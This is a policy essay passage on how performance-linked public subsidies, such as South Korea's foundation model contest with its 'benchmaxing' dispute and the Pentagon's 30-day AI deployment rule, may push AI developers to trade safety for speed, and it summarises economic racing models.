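South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched the contest in June 2025 to develop foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models that companies can adapt to many tasks. The ministry wanted models built in South Korea that would reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Segye Ilbo's *Foundation Model Project Reorganised Around Industry* reports that the benchmark was the best models released in the previous six months. Unlike Cunard's fixed speed target, this one rose whenever an American or Chinese company released a better model.

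The ministry chose five teams in August 2025. It planned to test them every six months until only one or two remained, according to Segye Ilbo's *National AI Project Unveiled*. The remaining teams get to use graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. For the second half of 2026, the ministry promised each team about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, up from 768 in the first half. An official estimated that renting them for six months would cost about 40 billion won per team, according to An Se-jun's *120 Billion Won of GPU Support for Three 'National AI' Teams* (2026).

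This is a subsidy in kind. A team cannot spend the chips on salaries, but it can put the money it saves on computing toward other work, including safety. It can also use the chips to run safety tests, though whether it does depends partly on what it must do to stay in the contest.

In the first round, the teams' models took 13 common tests of specialist knowledge, reasoning, coding and Korean. ZDNet Korea's *Government Adds Individual Benchmarks to First Evaluation* (2026) reports that each team could add two tests suited to its own model. Experts and users also rated the models. LG AI Research won all three parts, with 33.6 of the 40 points for tests, 31.6 of the 35 from experts and all 25 from users.

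The ministry announced the results in January 2026 and eliminated NC AI, which had the lowest score, and Naver Cloud. According to ZDNet Korea's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage Pass First Evaluation* (2026), Naver Cloud was among the top four, but the ministry ruled that it had not trained its model entirely from scratch. Motif Technologies, a startup the ministry had passed over in 2025, then won an extra place.

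The second round ended in August 2026. Benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) were again worth 40 points, experts' ratings 35 and users' ratings 25. This time, 25 of the benchmark points came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an American company's ranking of models from around the world. A South Korean government agency awarded the other 15 using its own tests.

| Team | Size of model (billions of parameters) | Score on the index | Total in the contest |
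|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 688 | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 250 | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 750 | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 314 | 47 | 65.8 |

Motif had by far the best score on the index, ranking tenth in the world, but it finished last and left the contest. The ministry told reporters that experts and users had found Motif's model less practical than the others (Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). If the ministry converted index scores to contest points proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only four contest points, less than the five-point gap between the best and worst user ratings.

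The contest had also moved far from its original target. The ministry put the gap between the best South Korean model and the world's best at 16 points on the index, so the world's best scored 63. Motif reached 75 per cent of that score, and Upstage, the best of the surviving teams, 59 per cent.

Support in the contest depends on passing a threshold, as Cunard's subsidy did. Motif fell 3.2 points short of LG and lost about 40 billion won of support over the next six months. SK Telecom beat LG by 1.6 points but received no extra computing power for it. A team near the threshold therefore has a strong reason to gain a few points quickly, especially when scores are as close as these were.

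### The dispute over training for the test

When a government announces which tests it will use, a developer can write thousands of practice tasks that resemble them and train its model on those tasks. South Korean commentators call this "benchmaxing". Some of it is legitimate, since a team that wants its model to write better code has to train it on code. But such training can also raise the score much more than the ability the test is supposed to measure, which is the distortion Baker described.

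The dispute began when people in the industry said that AfterQuery, an American data company, had approached teams in the contest around the time of a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. According to Seo Hyo-bin's *Ministry Reviews Third-Round Evaluation After 'Benchmaxing' Dispute* (2026), AfterQuery suggested that its data and methods could raise the teams' scores on particular benchmarks.

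AfterQuery later announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif's model and highlighted the model's results on several benchmarks, two of which were then part of the index. Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, denied that the company had trained for the test. In an interview for Seo's *Motif's Chief Denies 'Benchmaxing'* (2026), he said that a useful AI agent has to perform many kinds of task, so it needs data on them. He argued that if the data made the model a better agent, its scores would naturally rise.

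The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company replied that it had found no proof of systematic memorisation or overfitting, in which a model learns a test's particular features so closely that it does badly on other tasks. The ministry also considered the experts' assessments, concluded that the competition had been fair, and left the scores unchanged.

This finding makes outright cheating less likely, but Motif's score may still have overstated its model's ability, because a model can improve its score by practising on similar tasks without memorising any answers. Artificial Analysis saw only the model's responses, so it could not tell how Motif had trained the model. A few days earlier, Artificial Analysis had acknowledged that training for a benchmark could raise scores without improving real performance, as Kim Mi-jung reported in *Artificial Analysis Responds to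 the 'Benchmaxing' Dispute* (2026). It said it was strengthening its technical safeguards.

The lower ratings from experts and users would fit the suspicion that Motif had trained for the test, but they could also reflect that Motif, a small research company, had fewer ways to show that its model was useful. SK Telecom already used its model in large commercial services, and Upstage had tested its own on the internet portal Daum. A better way to check the suspicion would be to compare Motif's index score with its results on new tests that the team had not known about.

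Motif filed a formal objection on 27 August and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. That evening, the ministry published the teams' total scores without warning, according to Lee Seung-hyun's *Is Motif's Objection Justified?* (2026). Motif did not regain its place despite its high benchmark score, so any training for the test was not enough in this round. Such training might be enough in another contest that gave the index more weight.

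The ministry is revising the scoring for the third round with the three remaining teams. One of them wants benchmarks to count for less because even a fairly small model can raise its score by concentrating on a few tests. The argument is reasonable, but the change would also help all three teams, which scored much lower than Motif on the index.

Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed using global indexes either as a pass-or-fail test or for 20 to 30 per cent of the score. He warned that giving them more weight would direct the national budget towards a foreign leaderboard (Seo, *How to Run the Third Evaluation*, 2026). The index's 25 per cent weight in the second round was already within his range. He also wanted the ministry to replace general impressions of usability with figures that others could check, such as response times and running costs.

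### Did safety count?

Safety had some influence on the second round, but the published criteria did not make it a condition of support. Seo's *Upset in the Global AI Benchmark Evaluation* (2026) lists the nine tests combined in the index. They covered office work, banking tasks, coding on a computer terminal, scientific programming, difficult questions across many subjects, graduate-level science, physics research, long documents, and factual accuracy. None tested whether a model would disobey its operator or help someone build a weapon.

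The factual accuracy test comes closest to safety because it also measures how often a model makes up an answer instead of responding "I don't know". It was worth less than 4.5 of the contest's 100 points, since it shared the index's general abilities category with the test on long documents. Segye Ilbo's *The AI Fight Was Not Decided by Weight Class* reports that this category made up 18 per cent of the index, agent tasks 34 per cent, and coding and scientific reasoning 24 per cent each.

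Experts also gave LG credit for managing AI risks, and its model ranked ninth in the world for avoiding invented answers, according to OhmyNews' *Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research Advance*. But this credit did not decide who stayed in. LG finished 3.2 points ahead of Motif, and the experts' ratings of the best and worst teams differed by only 2.4 points, so LG would have stayed in even if the experts had rated the two equally.

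The government agency's own tests, worth 15 points, may have included some on safety, and so may the experts' detailed criteria. Even then, a team could have made up for a poor safety result with points from other categories. The ministry said it eliminated Naver over originality and Motif over usability. Originality was a pass-or-fail requirement, since Naver's high score could not make up for failing it. The ministry could have made passing a safety test a requirement too.

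The six-month deadlines may also have affected how the teams divided their effort. Segye Ilbo suggests that LG put so much into building a larger model that it had too little time for post-training, when developers prepare a trained model for practical use and usually teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The multitask problem could arise this way in an AI contest, although LG's result on invented answers suggests that its model's reliability did not suffer.

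### The frontier programme for 2027

The ministry began to doubt the contest after Anthropic, an American developer, previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said progress had since accelerated and the gap with the leaders had widened. In May and June, officials consulted about ten experts from major AI companies, who reportedly agreed that South Korea needed investment on a different scale (Korea JoongAng Daily).

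In its budget proposal for 2027, the government set aside 4.7 trillion won for a separate frontier programme. That is over a hundred times the value of the chips that one team receives in a round of the contest. Seo's *Science Ministry to Put 9.4 Trillion Won into AI Next Year* (2026) gives the main items:

| Item | Budget |
|---|---|
| 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation | 3.85 trillion won |
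| About a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of training data | 800 billion won |
| Training specialists in generative AI | 25 billion won |

The National Assembly passed the budget in December 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science Ministry sets 2027 budget at $22.5B with focus on AI transformation* reports that it included 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent. The programme therefore seems to have passed almost unchanged.

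The ministry had first considered giving this work to the contest's two winners. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that this might have looked like favouritism, because each company would have received at least 10,000 GPUs instead of 1,000. The ministry therefore chose an open tender and decided to buy shares instead of making a grant. Officials wanted the public to share in any profits, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026).

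The published terms are still incomplete. The ministry plans to choose a lead developer through the tender, possibly in February 2027, and begin work in March. Single companies, groups of companies and firms created for the purpose can apply (The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*). The winner must attract private investment to match the state's, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the finances.

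In early October, officials had not decided whether to allow foreign investors or how much preference to give the contest's winners. They promised to outline the criteria later that month. In mid-October, the journalist Yoo Sun-hee was still complaining that companies could not tell what the programme would offer them or how the ministry would choose among them (*4.7 Trillion Won for Frontier AI, but No Blueprint Yet* (2026)). By then, officials had described conditions concerning money, ownership and capability, but had not said whether applicants would need to pass a safety test.

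Their aim is more modest than the programme's name suggests. In An's *Foundation Model Project Will Continue* (2026), Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. He hoped instead to come close to China's best open models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese developers will also improve their models in 2027, so that target will rise.

Buying shares creates different incentives from running a contest. A team in a contest has to pass the next review, while a company partly owned by the state has to become valuable. The government would gain if a model sold well and lose money if a safety concern delayed its release. But a large shareholder can ask for a board seat and insist on outside testing if it negotiates these rights before investing.

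It is also unclear how much of the 4.7 trillion won is a subsidy, because that depends on what private investors would have done. Seo's *Frontier AI Was Not Ordered by the President* (2026) reports a parliamentary debate in which the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the state's contribution at 5 trillion won and the private one at 11 trillion. If investors freely put in twice as much as the state on the same terms, the state's investment may involve little or no subsidy. But Park suspected that companies would feel pressure to take part, in which case their investment would be weak evidence that the terms were commercial.

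The new programme has left the contest's remaining teams uncertain about their support. Ryu said the two winners would still receive 1,000 GPUs each throughout 2027. But the ministry told Korea JoongAng Daily that it had no separate budget for the contest's GPUs and no specific plan for distributing the new ones. The contest's rules had always allowed the government to reduce or suspend support if its budget changed. A startup in one of the teams complained to Segye Ilbo that companies bear all the risk when policy changes.

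A developer that may lose its support in six months, like the Collins Line after 1854, has less to gain from precautions whose benefits take years to appear. It also has a reason to produce an impressive result before officials next review the budget. There is no evidence that any South Korean team has cut back on safety because of this.

Experts also disagree about whether to keep both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the contest's models with little purpose. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University argues that the country also needs small and specialised models, and that improving existing models might be faster than starting again (The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

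### What the Pentagon wants from AI suppliers

In the United States, the clearest written preference for speed comes from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. On 9 January 2026, its head, Pete Hegseth, sent senior officials a new AI strategy in which he described military AI as a race (Department of War (2026)). He told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange for suppliers' latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition".

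Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI usually means that a system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. If he meant that, he was telling officials to accept models that might behave in unintended ways to get them sooner.

Under the 30-day rule, the period begins when a developer releases a model to the public, so a developer that wants another month of safety testing can delay the release without breaking the rule. The rule mainly puts pressure on the work after release, when someone has to adapt the model to military networks, check its security and find out how it behaves in military tasks. A developer that already runs its model in the cloud may be ready quickly, in which case most of the delay would come from the department's own approvals.

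Hegseth's other instructions weaken those approvals. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The board could therefore waive a safety test that the department had introduced on its own authority if the test delayed a model.

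The department will also measure its staff by speed. Hegseth asked for monthly figures on how quickly the main projects put AI into use and told the AI office to rank many other projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and how much it contributes to their missions. An official who stops a project over a safety concern would do worse on these measures, at least in the short term, just as an air mail manager who cancelled a flight made the service look less reliable.

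The 30-day rule's effect on suppliers depends on details Hegseth left to others, such as its numerical weight and whether a company that takes 45 days is penalized. The rule also shares its status as a "primary" criterion with tests of whether models answer objectively. The deadline will affect who wins contracts only if some large suppliers can meet it and others cannot, in which case it will work like the thresholds in earlier subsidies.

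In mid-2025, the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These look more like ordinary purchases than subsidies. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to civilian agencies for a nominal $1. In effect, the two companies were subsidising the government, probably in the hope of winning more valuable business later.

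### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Officials had 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to every contract for AI services. Under this wording, the supplier could not restrict what the military does with a model, though Congress and the courts still could.

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from military work.

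Courts have ruled differently on the government's response. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The designation was still in force in mid-November.

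The dispute is about who decides how the military uses a model, so it is not evidence that the 30-day rule has made any model less safe. It does show that a supplier may risk all of its military business by insisting on a safety limit, since the designation threatened all of Anthropic's. A penalty clause would have cost Anthropic only part of a payment. Other suppliers may now hesitate to ask for similar limits. The government's supporters can reply that elected officials, rather than a private company, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful product.

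### How much the money matters

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it did not depend on the Pentagon's money. In August 2025, it reported annualised revenue of more than $5 billion. Its military contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 2 per cent of that revenue each year. The Collins Line, by contrast, relied on government mail payments for about 40 per cent of its early receipts, so it could hardly have refused the government's terms.

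South Korea's frontier developer would be somewhere in between. If Park's figures are right, the state would provide about 31 per cent of its capital, and the public chips would be essential to its work. If the government wrote safety requirements into the terms before investing, it could therefore influence the developer's safety practices much more than the Pentagon could influence Anthropic's.

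American developers could also become more dependent on public support. In 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested a government loan guarantee, which would help a company borrow more cheaply to build data centres. These cost far more than any of the Pentagon's AI contracts. Taxpayers would have to cover the guaranteed debts if the company failed, so the government would have a financial interest in its survival. Officials might then find it harder to delay one of the company's models, even without a contract that rewarded speed.

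## What do models of AI racing say about subsidies?

Economists study the pressures on AI developers with racing models, which are mathematical models of rivals who choose between speed and safety. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early one. According to its abstract, reproduced in *A model of AI development*, each team has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. More teams, or more enmity between them, can make a disaster more likely.

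A subsidy can make inputs cheaper, make winning more valuable, or change the number of competitors. South Korea's contest does all three. Its free chips make training cheaper, the promise of more chips makes a high score more valuable, and each elimination round leaves fewer supported teams. The Pentagon's preference for suppliers that deliver new models within 30 days only makes speed more valuable.

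Performance-linked subsidies mainly raise the prize for winning, but many results on AI subsidies concern the price of computing power. Those results do not necessarily apply to a bonus for speed or capability.

### Cheaper computing power

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer spends x units on performance and y units on safety, its performance (p) and safety (s) are:

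p = B × x^β

s = A × y^α ÷ p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β determine how quickly returns diminish. If β is 0.5, the developer needs four times as much computing power to double its performance.

The exponent θ (theta) determines how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the safety that a given amount of computing power produces. If θ is 0, performance makes no difference to safety. θ can be negative if only safe systems perform well, which may be true of driverless cars because customers want both safety and performance. θ plays much the same role as γ in the multitask model.

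Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so one with a performance of 3 has a 75 per cent chance of beating a rival with a performance of 1. Jensen and colleagues express safety, s, as odds. A developer with s = 4 has odds of 4 to 1 against causing a disaster, or an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one. In the main version of their model, losers can cause disasters as well as winners, so two developers with these odds have a 64 per cent chance of a safe outcome.

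The winner earns a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. A disaster destroys the prize and costs every developer d. If σ is the chance of a safe outcome, q the developer's chance of winning and r the price of computing power, its expected payoff is:

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + y)

In equilibrium, no developer could raise its payoff by changing x or y while its rivals' choices stayed the same. Jensen and colleagues could not find a formula for the equilibrium, so they used a computer to adjust each developer's choices until the choices stopped changing. They tested their claims at many parameter values but did not prove them.

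The effect of cheaper computing power depends on whether safety rises or falls when a developer expands. Doubling both x and y multiplies safety, s, by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, safety rises by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5 but falls by 16 per cent if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues found that, among identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a safe outcome less likely if θ is greater than α/β and more likely if θ is smaller.

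The evidence does not settle which case applies to AI. Many experiments support the formula for performance, but Jensen and colleagues point out that there is far less research on how safety grows with computing power. They cite a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly with size. But giving harmless answers is only one part of safety, and other parts may be harder to improve.

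### A bigger prize

Jensen and colleagues fixed the prize at 1, but their formula can also show what happens if a government raises it to W. Dividing the whole payoff by W does not change which choice is best, and gives:

σq − (1 − σ)(d/W) − (r/W)(x + y)

This is the original payoff with both the price of computing power and the cost of a disaster divided by W. Doubling the prize therefore has the same effect as halving both. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* uses the same model to show that developers choose less safety when a disaster would cost them less.

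The table gives an example with two identical developers. A is 10, the three exponents are 0.5, and B, d and r all start at 1.

| Policy | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|
| No subsidy | 73.1% |
| Computing power at half price | 75.5% |
| Prize doubled | 71.9% |

Cheaper computing power helps in this example because θ is smaller than α/β, but a bigger prize still does harm. The differences are small and depend on the numbers chosen, but they show that a good argument for giving developers cheap chips may not justify giving them a prize for capability.

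### Helping one developer

A government may prefer to support one company, as South Korea plans to do when it chooses a lead developer in 2027. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy for one developer could make a disaster almost impossible. Because its rivals could hardly compete, the developer could stop concentrating on performance and use its cheap computing power for safety.

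A smaller subsidy can have the opposite effect. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, explains that a developer that is only slightly behind may sacrifice safety to catch up.

The favourable result for large subsidies also assumes that the size of the prize does not depend on performance. Jensen and colleagues warn that the result would not strictly hold if developers valued performance for reasons other than winning. A performance-linked subsidy would give them such a reason, because a company paid for every extra point on a benchmark would still want those points after its rivals had given up.

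If the government can afford only a modest subsidy, the best recipient depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues modelled two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and a subsidy that halved the recipient's price for computing power. When θ was fairly high, subsidising the stronger developer was best because a bigger lead reduced its incentive to cut corners. When θ was higher still, subsidising neither was best. When θ was low, subsidising the weaker developer could be better because a wider gap would have pushed that developer to take more risks.

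In the model, whether a government should subsidise the more safety-conscious developer depends partly on why that developer is more safety-conscious. Subsidising it improves safety if its rival thinks safety is extremely easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. But a developer might also be safety-conscious because it would lose more in a disaster. In one example, a developer expected to lose twice as much as its rival, yet subsidising the rival was safer at every value of θ shown. Cheaper computing power reduced the rival's need to cut corners, while the careful developer remained fairly careful even though it had fallen behind.

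This result may depend on the assumption that losers can cause disasters. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the leading team can cause a disaster, so a team with no chance of winning drops out. In Jensen's model, developers always have a reason to buy some performance, and those that fall behind may take more risks instead of giving up.

### Paying for safety plans

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager later compared general subsidies with three policies aimed at safety. The first subsidises only safety research. The second subsidises all of a developer's spending if an auditor certifies that its plans will reach a set level of safety. The third penalises developers that fail such an audit. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen's summary of the work, reports that all three generally promote safety better than a subsidy that developers can spend as they like. Subsidies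 for certified plans and penalties for failed audits can both achieve significantly more safety than subsidies for safety research, and at a lower cost.

One likely reason is that a subsidy for safety research does not limit performance. In the 2023 formulas, a developer with more safety research can push performance further before the added risk outweighs the better chance of winning. Certification prevents this because the developer loses the subsidy if its plan is less safe than required.

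The auditor must judge how safe the developer will be after receiving the money. A developer that is careful today might use cheap computing power to race harder. Certification avoids this problem because the recipient must still meet the standard. Unsubsidised rivals might also respond recklessly, but certification avoids this if every developer can qualify.

The payment also has to cover what a developer gives up. Suppose two equal developers compete for a $10 billion prize, and certification requires one to move a tenth of its performance computing to safety. If β is 0.5, its performance falls by about 5 per cent and its chance of winning falls from 50 to 48.7 per cent. That costs it about $130 million on average, minus whatever it gains from a lower risk of disaster. If the rival makes the same change, neither falls behind. If another government programme doubled the prize, the loss from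 moving computing power to safety would double.

Developers might even welcome a penalty. If each would rather be safe but fears that its rival will cut corners, a penalty that binds both can let them slow down without fear of falling behind.

### More competitors

Whether extra resources help or harm can depend on the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

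When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that this is because a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it left the race, so it may as well stay and try to win.

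Giving every firm more resources speeds up AGI no matter how many firms there are. When the number of firms is below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms use some of the resources for safety. Above the critical number, the extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda therefore suggested both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A subsidy that brings in a new developer could push the market past the critical number.

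Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a cautious public project could improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private developers to be more careful. This argument supports a project with that priority, but it would not support a public developer whose funding depended on catching up with the leaders.

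### How much the prize adds to the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much of a race comes from competition for the prize. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. It devotes a fixed 5 per cent to safety and the rest to serving customers.

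Going faster improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize and brings its profits forward. It also leaves less time for safety research, which makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe would destroy the value of every developer, but each one ignores the part of the risk that falls on its rivals.

Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the risk before a developer will accept it. For N identical developers, the required reduction is:

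Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here, r is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience for profits, κ (kappa) is how much a one-month lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 7.5 per cent and π at one half, the result is 8.25 per cent a month. Under a common rule that set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint profits, a reduction of only 0.25 per cent would justify the delay, because one of them would win the prize however fast they all went.

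The table shows the results for three developers. The prize is initially worth three times what each developer would keep without winning it.

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing for a prize one-third the size | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| Racing for a prize three times the size | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
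| Separate choices, prize not linked to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rows with different prizes come closest to showing the effect of a performance-linked subsidy. A subsidy has little effect unless it is large compared with the commercial prize. By Gan's formula, increasing the prize by 10 per cent would raise the required reduction in risk only from 8.25 to about 8.6 per cent. A subsidy of a few hundred million dollars would therefore matter little to developers who expect to win a market worth hundreds of billions, but it could matter much more to a smaller company.

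A bonus for speed can add pressure even if every developer can earn it. Suppose the government paid each developer 0.1 per cent of its expected value for every month it saved, whether or not it beat its rivals. By the same derivation, this would raise the required reduction by 0.3 percentage points, because each of the three developers counts only a third of the risk its speed creates.

In Gan's model, removing the contest for the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If each developer already has to count all the risk that its own research creates, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two figures is about 65 per cent, but no single percentage can describe the effect of the prize, because the contest and developers' failure to count all the risk they create reinforce each other.

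These figures are also scenario assumptions rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research and set κ to produce that share. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if Gan removes it first, 20 per cent if it is removed second, and 44 per cent on average.

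The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of developers in Gan's main calculations, from 53 per cent with two to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Unlike Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan lets each new developer bring its own computing power. If each also adds a fixed risk of its own, developers may slow down when a new rival enters, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested.

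Requiring more safety research reduces the risk, but developers offset part of the benefit by doing more capability research. If developers each had to spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety, they would increase capability research to the maximum of 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce the chance to 4 per cent. A subsidy for safety research may therefore work better with a limit on speed, which the White House accord of September 2026 lacks.

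A government could also remove the prize for being ahead by requiring developers to publish their capability findings immediately. In Gan's model, this requirement slows developers to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers might publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use the published findings.

### A flat payment or a payment for progress

A subsidy can make developers more cautious by giving them something to lose. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn more as their technology advances but lose all future profits if there is a disaster. If the firms can see each other stop, neither goes beyond the point where the percentage gain in profit from further progress equals the added risk of disaster.

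Suppose a firm makes a profit of $100 million a year, another year of development would add $10 million to that, and the risk of disaster is 8 per cent a year. The firm would continue, because its profit would grow by 10 per cent a year. If the government paid it a flat $50 million a year, the same $10 million would be a gain of only 6.7 per cent, and the firm would have a reason to stop. If the government instead paid $5 million for the year's progress, the gain would rise to 15 per cent and the firm would continue.

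The flat payment encourages caution only if a disaster would end it and the firm does not have to keep advancing to receive it.

### Rewards and penalties for conduct

A race can push developers into risks that leave all of them worse off. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues modeled a population of developers who copy the most successful strategies. Safe developers work at speed 1, while unsafe ones work at a higher speed, v, but have a probability z of losing everything.

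When the final prize is large and close, and z is above 1 − 1/v, developers do better on average if all are safe. But safe behaviour becomes the norm only if z is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3v). The 3 comes from how developers share the prize. An unsafe developer wins all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, for a total of 1½. That is three times the total for a safe developer, which wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

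If unsafe developers are 50 per cent faster, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between the two thresholds, developers would gain from safety but tend to choose speed. Below 33 per cent, forcing them to be safe makes them worse off in the model because the benefit of speed outweighs the risk. This calculation counts only the developers' gains and losses, so harm to the public could justify safety rules at much lower risk.

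A government that added a very large prize could turn a slow race into a fast one. In the main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and each step towards it earns 4. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 a step and speed matters most. If it takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 a step, so the earnings from each step matter more, and safe behaviour does better if disasters or the detection of unsafe work are likely enough.

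Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) extended this work to rewards and penalties in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. They found that penalties can slow unsafe developers but may also reduce innovation through over-regulation. In several scenarios, rewards for following safety measures can speed up development while keeping it safe. A government that wants faster progress may therefore do better to pay for safe conduct than to pay for speed and punish accidents later.

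### Where the models agree and disagree

In most of these models, developers take more risks when the reward for being first is larger, so some proposals aim to reduce that reward. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers an agreement to share the winner's gains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds that enough sharing, or enough private liability for unsafe deployment, can stop developers from deploying AI with negative expected value. A subsidy paid only to the winner would widen the gap in payoffs between winner and losers that sharing is meant to close.

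The models differ on how rivals respond to a cautious developer. UChicago Harris reports that when one firm makes a convincing commitment to safety, competitors should also slow down. In Gan's main example, they slow only partly. If one of three developers almost stops capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, which achieves 27 per cent of the risk reduction from a common rule. If one developer slows only slightly and the prize is small enough, the others may speed up. Jensen and colleagues also found that helping a careful developer could make its rival more reckless.

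The models also disagree about close races. In Jensen's model, developers choose only once and often cut corners when they are evenly matched. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed over time. If they are level and only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, both can pause. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms may race until disaster if they notice a rival's pause too late or doubt that the rival will ever stop.

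The models also differ on whether greater danger makes developers slow down. In Tan's model, a catastrophe hurts everyone equally, whoever causes it, so the prospect of a worse one does not discourage a developer from going first. In Gan's model, developers can reduce the danger by waiting, because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, developers in Gan's main scenario would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule.

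The most important assumption about subsidies that make computing power cheaper is whether safety can keep up with capability. If it can, these subsidies may make AI safer, especially when there are few developers. Otherwise, a general subsidy is likely to increase the danger.

The result for subsidies tied to safety depends on whether the funder can tell how safe a developer is. In Jensen's model, the auditor knows how safe a developer will be from the developer's spending plan. A real auditor would have to rely on tests, and developers could train for those tests just as they can train for a capability benchmark.

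## Would conditional subsidies for frontier AI repeat the old failures?

The argument that subsidies for frontier AI would repeat the old failures has four premises: the money is large enough to change what a developer does, it pays for speed or capability because these are easy to measure, the developer gives up safety in ways the funder cannot see, and the funder will not stop the work over a danger. Rocky Flats came close to meeting all four, because Rockwell earned fees for weapons production while waste leaked unnoticed at a plant the Energy Department needed. Operation Warp Speed also paid heavily for speed, but the FDA could see the trial results and refuse a vaccine.

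### Who needs the money

A team in South Korea's contest receives computing power worth about $30 million every six months. The startup Upstage would struggle to replace that computing power, while LG and SK Telecom belong to industrial groups that could buy the chips themselves. The same elimination threshold therefore puts more pressure on Upstage, the smallest team.

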